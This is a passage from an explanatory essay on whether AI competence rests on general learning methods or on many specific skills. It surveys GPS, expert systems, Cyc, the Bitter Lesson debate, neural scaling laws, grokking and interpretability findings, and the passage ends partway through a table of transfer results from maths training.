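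These subfields advanced together largely because researchers began to use the same method in all of them, training large neural networks on large collections of text, sound or images. ChatGPT's sudden ability to do five of the survey's tasks is hard to reconcile with the idea that each subfield needs its own advance. It fits more easily with Hanson's claim that competence consists of many specific skills, since one training process may have produced them all. But a subfield can also succeed separately. In constraint satisfaction, programs had overtaken people long before anyone built a large language model.

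Robotics was clearly behind when Levermore made his assessment. No robot could fold laundry like a store employee, assemble any LEGO set from its instructions or outrun the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets. Several companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but a demonstration doesn't establish that a robot can handle unfamiliar laundry as quickly or reliably as a person. Dollar's estimate of under 1% for grasping therefore remains harder to dismiss than the forecasts for language, although he had noticed acceleration even in 2014. One likely reason for the lag is that people have written an enormous amount of text but left no comparable record of their hands' forces and movements. If so, robots may mainly lack training data, which companies could collect without first inventing a new learning method for each kind of object.

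## Has AI advanced through general methods or through built-in expert knowledge?

The founders of AI looked for a shared method in reasoning rather than in learning, long before neural networks provided one for many subfields. Their best-known attempt was so disappointing that many researchers turned against general methods for decades.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who later studied chess masters, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS used a method called *means-ends analysis*, which the university notes *General Problem Solver (GPS)* outline. A person first gave the program the possible states of a problem, the operators (actions that change one state into another), and a table linking each kind of difference between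 states to the operators that might reduce it. GPS then followed a short routine:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick a difference between them.
2. Find an operator in the table that might reduce that difference.
3. Apply the operator if its conditions hold. If they don't, make those conditions a new goal and return to the first step.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so starting it becomes the new goal. It needs a new battery, a garage has batteries, and the parent can telephone the garage.

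GPS could use the same routine to solve logic proofs and river-crossing puzzles, but somebody had to write new states, operators and a new table for each area. Everyday problems also require specific knowledge, since a parent who needs a car battery has to know already that garages sell them. Writing down what GPS needed takes a few lines for a river puzzle, but for infectious diseases it would take much of what a specialist knows, and GPS had no general way to acquire that knowledge itself.

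GPS is therefore good evidence that a general reasoning procedure does not account for most of competence. It provides little evidence about general learning methods, because its programmers supplied its knowledge by hand. The approach lasted longer in psychology than in AI. According to *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012), it dominated research on how people solve problems until the early 1990s.

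### Expert systems

Edward Feigenbaum wrote the learning program EPAM as Simon's student, but he came to think that the power of AI systems lay in their knowledge. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an earlier paper of his which argued that general problem-solvers were too weak for difficult work, because even the best ones known, people, are weak outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra.

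His main example was DENDRAL, which he and his colleagues at Stanford began in 1965. It worked out the structure of organic molecules, partly from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures them. DENDRAL looked for patterns that revealed parts of the molecule and generated the structures that contained those parts. It then predicted the data each structure would produce and ranked the structures by how well these predictions matched the real data.

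*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how knowledge narrowed the search for a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. The last column is calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Source of knowledge added | Structures left | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
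| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | about 1.1 million |

The first principles of chemistry removed only a sixth of the remaining structures, which seems to favour specialised knowledge. But the rules of thumb were applied earlier, and may already have removed many structures that first principles would have ruled out. The last and largest reduction came from new measurements as well as new rules, because it used a different instrument, NMR. Feigenbaum says the program interpreted these measurements with a simple theory.

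DENDRAL also relied on a general method within chemistry. Its generator could list every legal molecular structure exactly once, and according to Feigenbaum no person could rival it at this. When DENDRAL also had to interpret instrument data, it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied rules. The generator worked for any molecule, but interpreting data for each new family required more specialist knowledge.

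Feigenbaum's group and its medical collaborators also built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Under one of its rules, if a patient had weakened defences and a rod-shaped bacterium from their blood tested negative on a standard staining test, this was moderate evidence that the bacterium was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic, most of the expert judges considered MYCIN's decisions at least as good as their own in 90% of the cases.

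The group then removed the rules about infections and used the remaining reasoning program for PUFF, which interpreted lung tests. PUFF needed 55 rules, which engineers drew from one expert using 100 cases. On 150 new cases it agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strict the definition of agreement was. The project took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 weeks of the engineers' time. This early measure of the effort needed to adapt a system is quite low for one narrow task. But the part that MYCIN and PUFF shared was the easy part, so a company that wanted a hundred such systems would have needed experts and engineers for each of them.

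Much like Polanyi, Feigenbaum thought that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he was more optimistic and believed that an engineer could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific problems with the expert. Since this was slow, his group also wrote META-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about how molecules break apart. It started with very general rules and made them more specific as long as the data supported them, then removed or refined those with too many exceptions. It recreated some rules that chemists had already supplied and discovered others for molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. So even in one of the main projects in favour of built-in knowledge, a program learned some of that knowledge from data.

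### Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for a million facts

By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems in fields from geology to finance. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, joined Feigenbaum in arguing for what they called the Knowledge Principle, that high competence comes mainly from specific knowledge about the task. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough for a program to do many useful tasks about as well as an ordinary practitioner.

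They also saw that these programs failed badly outside their own area. A program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Joining many expert systems together didn't solve the problem, because each one simplified the world in its own way. If somebody drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, a worker can see that the machine is still good for large parts but small ones might fall through. A scheduling program that represents the machine as a single item can't work this out, and neither can another program that uses the first one's description of the factory.

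Hanson plays down the design that connects modules, but Lenat and Feigenbaum found that the connections needed more knowledge as each module covered a wider area. This is a problem for the idea that AI could become broadly competent simply by accumulating modules. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that an intelligent program must be able to fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects, which they called the Breadth Hypothesis.

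They used "general knowledge" to mean facts such as that water flows downhill and that people live for one continuous stretch of time. Each of these facts is useful in many tasks, but there are a great many of them. Their view therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, since a mind could depend heavily on general knowledge that consists of many facts rather than a few principles.

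### Cyc

Lenat had begun carrying out this plan in 1984 with Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand. He and Feigenbaum thought that a program had to know a lot before it could learn quickly. Lenat's own learning programs, AM and Eurisko, had eventually stopped making progress, which he blamed on how little knowledge they started with. People were to enter knowledge until Cyc could learn faster by reading. Once Cyc had read what people already knew, it was to begin making discoveries.

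Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that this would take under a million *frames*, or structured entries for concepts. One estimate allowed 30 frames for each of the 30,000 articles in an encyclopedia, or 900,000 in total. Marvin Minsky reached 800,000 by assuming that people form four lasting memories an hour for the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and age 21. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. At 2,000 working hours a year, this allows about 24 minutes for each frame.

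Lenat knew the project was a gamble. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, he says that anyone who gets a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

He worked on Cyc until his death in 2023, from 1994 at his own company, Cycorp. Staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language based on logic, and sorted them into separate contexts so that a contradiction in one wouldn't spoil reasoning in the others. The project took well over a thousand person-years, at least five times the forecast, and accumulated more than twenty million facts and rules. These are smaller units than frames, so the total isn't directly comparable with the forecast of a million frames. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for particular projects, but it never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading.

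Cyc is strong evidence that writing down common sense by hand is impractical, but much weaker evidence against the Knowledge Principle. A program might need an enormous amount of specific knowledge, as Lenat thought, but get it another way.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton thinks AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. He argues that this always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress later slows or stops, and the breakthrough then comes from a method that can use much more computing power. He knows of two kinds of method that seem to do this without limit. *Search* examines many possible actions and their consequences, and *learning* adjusts a program in response to data or experience.

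He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, researchers in the 1970s built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods did better, and neural networks later did better still. In vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with networks that learned what to look for.

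The argument depends on how quickly computing power grows. If it grows a thousandfold in twenty years, as it did for AI researchers in the two decades before Hanson's survey, it grows tenfold in just under seven years. A hand-built shortcut that makes a program ten times as efficient is then worth about seven years of growth. That is a long time for a researcher who wants results before a three-year grant ends, so building in knowledge can be sensible for each researcher and still hold back the field. But if the shortcut doesn't prevent the program from using more computing power, there is no reason to give it up. Sutton accepts that the two approaches are compatible in principle but thinks they seldom are in practice.

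Sutton's examples support general methods more clearly than general programs. The machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess, and Sutton mentions that it used special hardware and software. Games also have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise by playing millions of them. Nursing and carpentry don't allow practice on that scale. Speech and vision are better evidence for ordinary work, but researchers still had large collections of recordings and pictures to train programs on.

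Sutton and Lenat reach different conclusions, but both combine simple methods with complex contents. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that an intelligent system needed only a simple method of reasoning and a vast amount of knowledge. Sutton and Lenat disagree mainly about whether people or machines should collect the contents.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successful programs still depended on a great deal of human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. His main example was the *convolutional neural network*, then the usual network for labelling pictures. Its designers allow for the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame by making the network look for the same small patterns at every position. Brooks thought that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude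 more computation. Sutton grants, in his own account of vision, that modern networks keep this feature.

Brooks also discussed a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People wouldn't make this mistake, he said, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in very different light. Engineers could build this ability into the network or try to teach it with a larger set of pictures. But people would have to collect and label the pictures, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including the electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

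Brooks is right that people still contributed, but for automation it matters how widely each contribution can be used. Building in the fact that objects can appear anywhere in an image has helped with faces, X-rays and road signs, while a rule about *Pseudomonas* helps only with infections.

One of his arguments has weakened since 2019. He wrote that most machine-learning problems needed a person to design a specific network. Google researchers introduced the *transformer* for translation in 2017, and developers now use this one general design for text, pictures, sound and computer code. It has fewer built-in assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network, but it can match or beat one when it has enough data. This is the pattern Sutton predicted, although people still choose much of the data.

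### Language models as evidence for both sides

Large language models fit Sutton's argument because one training method gives them knowledge of thousands of subjects. They also fit the Knowledge Principle, because that knowledge comes from an enormous amount of text that people wrote. A language model's knowledge of infections comes partly from the work of doctors, as MYCIN's did, but nobody had to interview the doctors and turn each answer into a rule.

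Language models are harder to reconcile with Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan. They mocked the hope that AI would work "if only our neural net were big enough", and expected learning to be too slow until people had entered a large store of knowledge by hand. Language models skipped that stage, on which Cyc spent decades. They start with random numbers and learn from text straight away. But they are trained on thousands of times more words than a person hears while growing up, which supports Brooks's complaint that something is missing from a method that needs so many more examples than people do. How much of what the models learn consists of general principles is a separate question, which depends on what the trained networks store.

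Sutton himself doesn't regard language models as a clear success for his view. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said they learn to predict what a person would say, rather than what will happen when they act. He thought they lack a real goal, so they can't learn from experience whether they did the right thing. He agreed that they use massive computing power, but said they also depend on human knowledge, which will eventually run out. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

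Patel replied that a model can combine the two kinds of learning, using text to gain the knowledge it needs before it starts to learn from its own attempts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point soon afterwards, describing training on text as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives animals a great deal before they have any experience. On that view, the text has the same role as the hand-written knowledge that Lenat wanted to start with.

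Developers already train models on human text and then use reinforcement learning to improve them. Better results from such models don't show who is right, since the models learn from both human knowledge and their own attempts. Sutton's prediction would gain much more support if a system that started without human text became competent at ordinary office work. AlphaGo Zero learned without examples of human play, but it learned only Go.

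### Drexler's forecast of AI services

A 2019 forecast by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, allows a more direct test of specialisation. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* described a future with many separate AI services, each far better than people at its own task. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex gives the examples of services that translate, design rockets or run election campaigns. The campaign service would be unable to design a rocket, just as Photoshop cannot run a spreadsheet.

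Alexander explains the reasoning with a comparison to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers build cars, cranes and guns as separate machines. Similarly, Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate programs in 2019, and there was no reason to combine them. Drexler accepted that some tasks need broad knowledge and the ability to learn quickly, but he thought a system with those abilities could still be one service among others.

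Drexler's picture has mostly been wrong so far as a forecast about models. In 2026 the leading companies mainly sell general models, in versions that differ in size and price, and customers use the same model to translate, draft contracts and write programs. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay that criticises Drexler's picture, claims that the leading general models are the best AI systems at almost every task AI can do well. It adds that when a specialised system beats them in medicine or law, the next general model usually overtakes it within months. The essay gives no data for this and understates the exceptions. Separate systems still predict protein structures, drive cars and play Go.

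The comparison with machines suggests why the forecast failed for language. Adding a crane to a car makes it heavier and so a worse car, but training a large model on legal documents needn't make it much worse at programming, and may even help. The developer also pays for most of the training once and can spread the cost over every use. Drexler's view fits better where a job needs a very different kind of data, or where a small program can do it more cheaply.

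Drexler's view also fits better as a forecast about products. The essay quotes the AI policy researcher Seb Krier, who argues that most of the value of AI will come from products that adapt models to particular users. A coding assistant, for example, may combine a general model with instructions, access to a company's files and a tool for running programs. Developers also give general models extra training on valuable tasks such as coding. One model can therefore support many specialised services, and companies can specialise in adapting it without building their own. Drexler is right about this part of the market, but because these services can share a general model, they give little support to the view that each area needs its own advance.

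People disagree about how much a general model still has to learn about each job. A commenter on the essay argues that giving a model the information it needs for a job in effect turns it into a specialised AI. The essay's author replies that the model usually needs little of this information, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years and spend part of that time learning skills common to the whole profession, which the model already has. But even a few months of experience is a lot for a system that can't reliably keep what it learns from one day to the next. Another commenter points out that a model can copy notes from other instances of itself only until its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, is full. If developers can't solve this problem, they will have to keep paying to adapt the same general model to each workplace.

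## Do trained neural networks contain general principles or many specific skills?

Language models learn chemistry, law and programming by one method, but a trained network might rely mostly on a few widely useful procedures, on a huge number of narrow ones, or on memory. Unlike psychologists studying people, researchers can read every number in a network, change it and see what happens. They can also measure how performance improves as networks grow, and most of the theory began with those measurements.

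### Scaling laws and the quantization model

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called the *loss*, is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. *Scaling laws* describe how the loss falls as developers add parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), data or computing power. The loss follows a power law over many orders of magnitude. If the exponent is 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in size cuts the part of the loss that a better model could avoid by about 21%. The trend is steady enough for developers to plan expensive training runs around it, but particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly.

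Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both observations. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They make three assumptions:

1. A network either has a given skill or doesn't have it.
2. Some skills reduce the error more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
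3. The k-th most useful skill helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive number.

To keep the mathematics simple, they also assume that each prediction depends on at most one skill, and that every skill reduces the error by the same amount wherever it applies. The scaling law follows in a few steps:

1. After a network has learned n skills, the removable error comes only from predictions that need skill n+1 or a later one.
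2. That error is proportional to the sum of k^−(a+1) over every k greater than n.
3. When n is large, the sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a.
4. The remaining error is therefore proportional to n^−a.

If a = 0.1, halving the remaining error takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10 = 1,024 times as many skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the network must also be 1,024 times as large. Suppose also that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. The number of skills it can learn from D examples is then proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), so halving the error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as much data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that training on the same text again doesn't help, because repetition creates no new examples of rare skills.

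The result depends heavily on a, as the table shows for a network that starts with no skills at all.

| Share of the removable error gone | Skills needed if a = 0.1 | Skills needed if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 580 | 18 |
| Three quarters | about 590,000 | about 590 |
| Seven eighths | about 610 million | about 19,000 |

Robin Hanson's argument about mental tools also relied on a power law, but he gave no exponent. Michaud and colleagues' quantization model suggests one for text prediction, since its a + 1 has the same role as Hanson's s. With an exponent of 1.1, the worker in the invented example, who has 100,000 tools, would get 36% of the total value from the ten best tools and half from the best 42. That is less favourable to Hanson than he would probably expect, though the other half would still be spread over nearly 100,000 minor tools. But a skill's usefulness for predicting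 text may be very different from its value to an employer. For example, knowing where commas go helps with far more predictions than knowing how to stop a stair bracket from twisting.

The model would also explain the general factor in benchmark scores without assuming a general ability, because a larger network has more skills of every kind.

### How good is the evidence for separate skills?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks. In each task, the network had to find which three digits out of 100 mattered and decide whether their sum was odd or even. Some tasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each task quite abruptly, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss fell smoothly because these sudden improvements came at different times. This shows that the proposed mechanism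 can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

Michaud and colleagues then looked at Pythia, a family of language models. The loss of the first six models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which would mean that halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. The seventh and largest model didn't fit the curve, and they left it out. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as it should under the theory if predicting the token takes one skill. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills. But they accept that there may be no separate skills and that learning may just be gradual.

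To find skills in the smallest Pythia model, they took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and calculated how training on each one would change its parameters. They grouped tokens that called for similar changes, assuming that the model used the same part of itself to predict them. Many of the 400 groups made sense. Most groups involved predicting the same token each time, but one contained number sequences. The theory implied that group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. However, on their artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave −1.1. With errors that large, it could hardly have detected a moderate failure of the theory.

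Mathematicians and physicists have since proved that the mechanism works in several simplified settings, which Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) list in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Results in settings closer to real language models are more mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls as networks get larger but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

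Other researchers have found scaling laws that don't need the model's assumptions. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small networks to predict random walks among 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links. Neither the links nor the walks followed a power law, but the loss still did. We therefore can't infer a power law of skills in language just because language models obey a scaling law, though language may well have one. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that researchers who don't allow for the error that no model could remove can estimate exponents at less than half their true size. As the table shows, raising the exponent from 0.1 to 0.2 divides the number of skills needed to remove half of the error by about 30, and the number needed to remove seven eighths of it by about 30,000.

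*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a different explanation. A network has to represent far more features of the world than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping patterns that interfere with each other, which is called *superposition*. In the paper's simplified model, a network with strong overlap represents every feature from the start, and making it wider reduces the interference. The loss then falls in inverse proportion to the width, and four families of open language models roughly fit this. If this explanation is right, larger networks improve because they represent the same features with less interference, rather than because they acquire extra skills. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the measurements on real models concern the part that turns the network's internal state into a choice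 of token. They don't establish what reduces the loss in the rest of the network.

Cagnetta and colleagues explain how loss falls with more data without referring to skills. Words that are far apart in a text are only weakly related, so a model needs more text to detect the relation. With more data, the model can use words further back, which reduces its uncertainty about the next word. They measured how quickly these relations weaken with distance and how much the uncertainty falls as the context gets longer. From those two measurements alone, they predicted how the loss would fall with more data on a collection of children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and their predictions closely matched the results. Learning to use more distant words may require many separate skills, so their result doesn't refute the quantization model. But they predicted the exponent from measurements of the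 text, whereas Michaud and colleagues had to infer theirs from the scaling law they wanted to explain.

### Skills that build on each other

Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, but suggested that letting some depend on others might be more realistic. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such dependence in nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested copies of each model saved at about twenty points in its training.

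The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They first learned to copy text, then to manipulate words and extract facts from a passage, and later to do arithmetic with several steps. They mostly learned combined tasks after the component tasks. The order was consistent only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed level of accuracy, rather than at a fraction of the model's own best score, so some of the agreement may mean that easy tasks are easy for every model. Still, Liu and colleagues could also predict a model's progress on a combined task from its progress on tasks that it represented internally in a similar way, which would be surprising if each task had its own unrelated skill.

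In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) revised the quantization model to allow for this. In their version, a network tends to learn a skill early if many examples need it and it is easy to learn given what the network can already do. For example, calculating x⁸ may be hard to learn directly but much easier once the network can square a number, because squaring three times gives the same result. They expect a language model to have a fairly small set of widely used routines, such as recognising a noun phrase, and a much larger number of specialised skills built on top of them, such as fixing a particular kind of programming error.

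This picture is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because most of the skills on the list would be narrow, as Hanson says, yet nearly all of them would depend on the same few routines. Minniti and colleagues tested their theory on artificial logic problems and on a network that writes numbers out in words, so applying it to large language models is still conjecture.

### A network that found a rule

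*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the calculations a trained network uses to produce its results. Its best-known example of a learned rule is for *modular addition*, or addition on a circle, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues used a circle of 113 numbers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), so 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, few enough for a network to memorise all the answers.

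They trained a small transformer on some of these questions and kept the rest for testing. At first the network answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the test questions, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After much more training, it could suddenly answer the test questions as well. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

When Nanda and colleagues analysed the network, they found that it had learned to do the sum by rotation. It represented each number as an angle on several circles, each with its own frequency, and combined the angles using trigonometric identities such as the formula for the cosine of a sum. They checked this by removing frequencies from the network's calculations. Removing the important ones showed how much the network still relied on memorised answers, and removing all the others showed how well the rule worked alone. Both measurements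 changed gradually long before the jump. The network had been building the rule for some time, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that leftover memorised answers interfered with it, and the jump came when training removed them.

A network can therefore succeed suddenly at a task it has been learning gradually, which is some evidence against a theory in which networks acquire each skill all at once. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern without any memorising stage. Its networks gradually developed useful internal features that had little visible effect, then abruptly mastered the task.

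In the dispute about competence, the rotation method counts as a specialised skill, because it is useless for anything except modular addition. People often call it a general algorithm, and it does cover every possible question of its type. But whether a network uses a rule or memorised cases is a different question from whether its skills are general or narrow, since a mind could consist entirely of rules and still need a hundred thousand of them.

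Networks can also learn more than one rule for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers solve modular addition by a method they named "Pizza" rather than the more familiar "Clock". It also describes a study of ordinary multi-digit addition in which the network handled each digit position separately and used different methods for different positions, whereas a person who learns column addition at school uses the same procedure for every column.

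### Heuristics, facts and procedures in language models

Those networks were trained only on arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) studied arithmetic in language models trained on ordinary text, and found "a bag of heuristics" but no single procedure for addition. Many individual units each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made certain answers more likely. One unit, for example, responded to results between 4 and 6 and favoured answers such as "5" and "005". One such rule can't do a sum alone, but several together can narrow down the answer. If one rule favours answers in the eighties and another favours answers that end in 5, 85 gets the most support.

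This is the clearest case of a network using many narrow tricks where a person could use one principle. But each trick helps with a range of questions, so the tricks aren't memorised sums. They resemble the elements in Godfrey Thomson's model of test scores, which are much narrower than a general ability but serve many tasks.

Facts usually don't follow from a general rule, so a network has to store them individually. For example, nothing about the word "France" reveals that its capital is Paris. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on artificial facts and calculated how much of the information the models could reproduce. The limit was about two bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A model with seven billion parameters could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than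 the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

So even a fairly small model can store an enormous amount of specific knowledge, and it need not rely on principles alone. But it has far too little room for all its training data. The models of that size in the study of learning order were each trained on up to a trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Even if each token carried only one bit of new information, that would be more than thirty times what the models could store at four bits per parameter. They therefore have to leave information out or represent it more compactly, for example with a rule that covers many cases.

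Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how language models answer factual questions and reasoning questions. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated which documents in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the training text most influenced each answer. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. But for three kinds of simple mathematical problem, the same document often had a similar influence on the answers to many problems of one kind. The most influential documents for these problems often showed how to reach a solution, using a formula or code.

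Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer reasoning questions by combining procedures from many documents, rather than by looking up the answers. This is good evidence against the idea that language models only retrieve text they have seen. It doesn't show that the models' procedures are very general, because the questions influenced by the same documents were of the same kind. A procedure for solving one type of equation would produce that result even if it helped with nothing else.

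Experiments with artificial training data suggest that some of what networks learn is more widely useful. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract sequences produced by simple algorithms, which contained no meaning or facts, and then on ordinary data. The early training improved later learning of language, computer code and mathematics, so the models had probably learned something useful for all three. But in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different types of sequence improved different reasoning abilities, so even this abstract training didn't produce one all-purpose ability to reason. Only tests of the finished models can show how well such abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

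### What decides whether a network memorises or finds a rule?

The best-supported explanation of grokking is that two solutions compete inside the network, one that memorises answers and one that applies a general rule. Developers often use *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks all of the parameters a little during training. This favours the solution that can give confident answers with smaller parameters. Memorising requires larger parameters with each added answer, whereas a rule requires about the same size however many questions it covers. If a rule requires a total parameter size of R and each memorised answer adds m, memorising requires less up to R/m examples and the rule requires less beyond that.

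*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this reasoning in 2023 to predict behaviour that nobody had reported before. They expected a network that had already learned the rule to go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples. Their experiments confirmed this, and they named it "ungrokking". A successful prediction like this is much better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. The same review reports that the size of a network's parameters at the start of training can also cause or prevent grokking, and that grokking also occurs in non-mathematical tasks.

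Whether a network learns general rules also depends on its storage capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a finding that models memorise until they fill their capacity, and only then begin to grok, or generalise. A network with plenty of spare capacity and few examples is under little pressure to learn a rule, even when a simple one exists. This may partly explain why language models do arithmetic by heuristics, since sums are only a small part of their training text, but nobody has shown that it does.

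The mix of training data can also determine whether a network builds on what it has already learned. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the solution to the first was a useful step towards the second. When the two tasks came up about equally often, the networks learned the first one first. With the same tasks, when the second came up five times as often, the networks mostly learned the second one first, apparently by a direct shortcut. If large models behave similarly, a company that trains a model very heavily on one profitable job may get a narrow skill where more varied training would have produced reusable ones. Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about teaching models one skill at a time would then apply to what the models learn as well as to the cost of training them.

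### How far do these findings apply to people?

We can't use the proportions of rules, heuristics and facts in a network to estimate the proportions in a skilled person such as a carpenter. Nobody has shown that the brain has anything like weight decay, or that it stores a fixed number of bits in each connection. Language models also learn from text written by people who were already competent, so a procedure found in a model may have come from explanations in that text.

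The networks do show that one learning method can produce all of these. The same basic procedure of small adjustments produced a trigonometric rule in one network and a large collection of crude tricks in another. This weakens Hanson's claim that learning itself is divided into hundreds of kinds, although it doesn't show that people learn by one method.

The explanation of grokking is harder to apply to people, because it implies that a learner with few examples should memorise, and people see far fewer examples than language models do. Chess masters partly fit this prediction, since they remember patterns on particular squares even when a more abstract description would cover more positions. Physics students don't seem to fit it, because they learn to apply the conservation of energy after a few hundred problems at most. But unlike a network that has to discover modular addition from bare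 examples, they have a teacher who states the law and years of earlier learning that make it easier to understand.

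## Does skill at trained tasks carry over to new ones in AI systems?

Researchers who study a network's internals can identify some of the procedures it uses, but they can rarely tell how much those procedures will help with an unfamiliar task. They can test this more directly by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others. This experiment is easier to control than it is with people, because researchers can train identical copies of one model in different ways.

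### Training on mathematics alone

Many of these experiments train models on mathematics, because a program can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at maths, and found that most models' gains in maths did not carry over to other subjects. Because these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion parameters. They trained some copies to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to maths problems. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its own solutions to the same problems reached the correct final answer. The table gives some of the scores as percentages, using the imitation copy that did best at maths.

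| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
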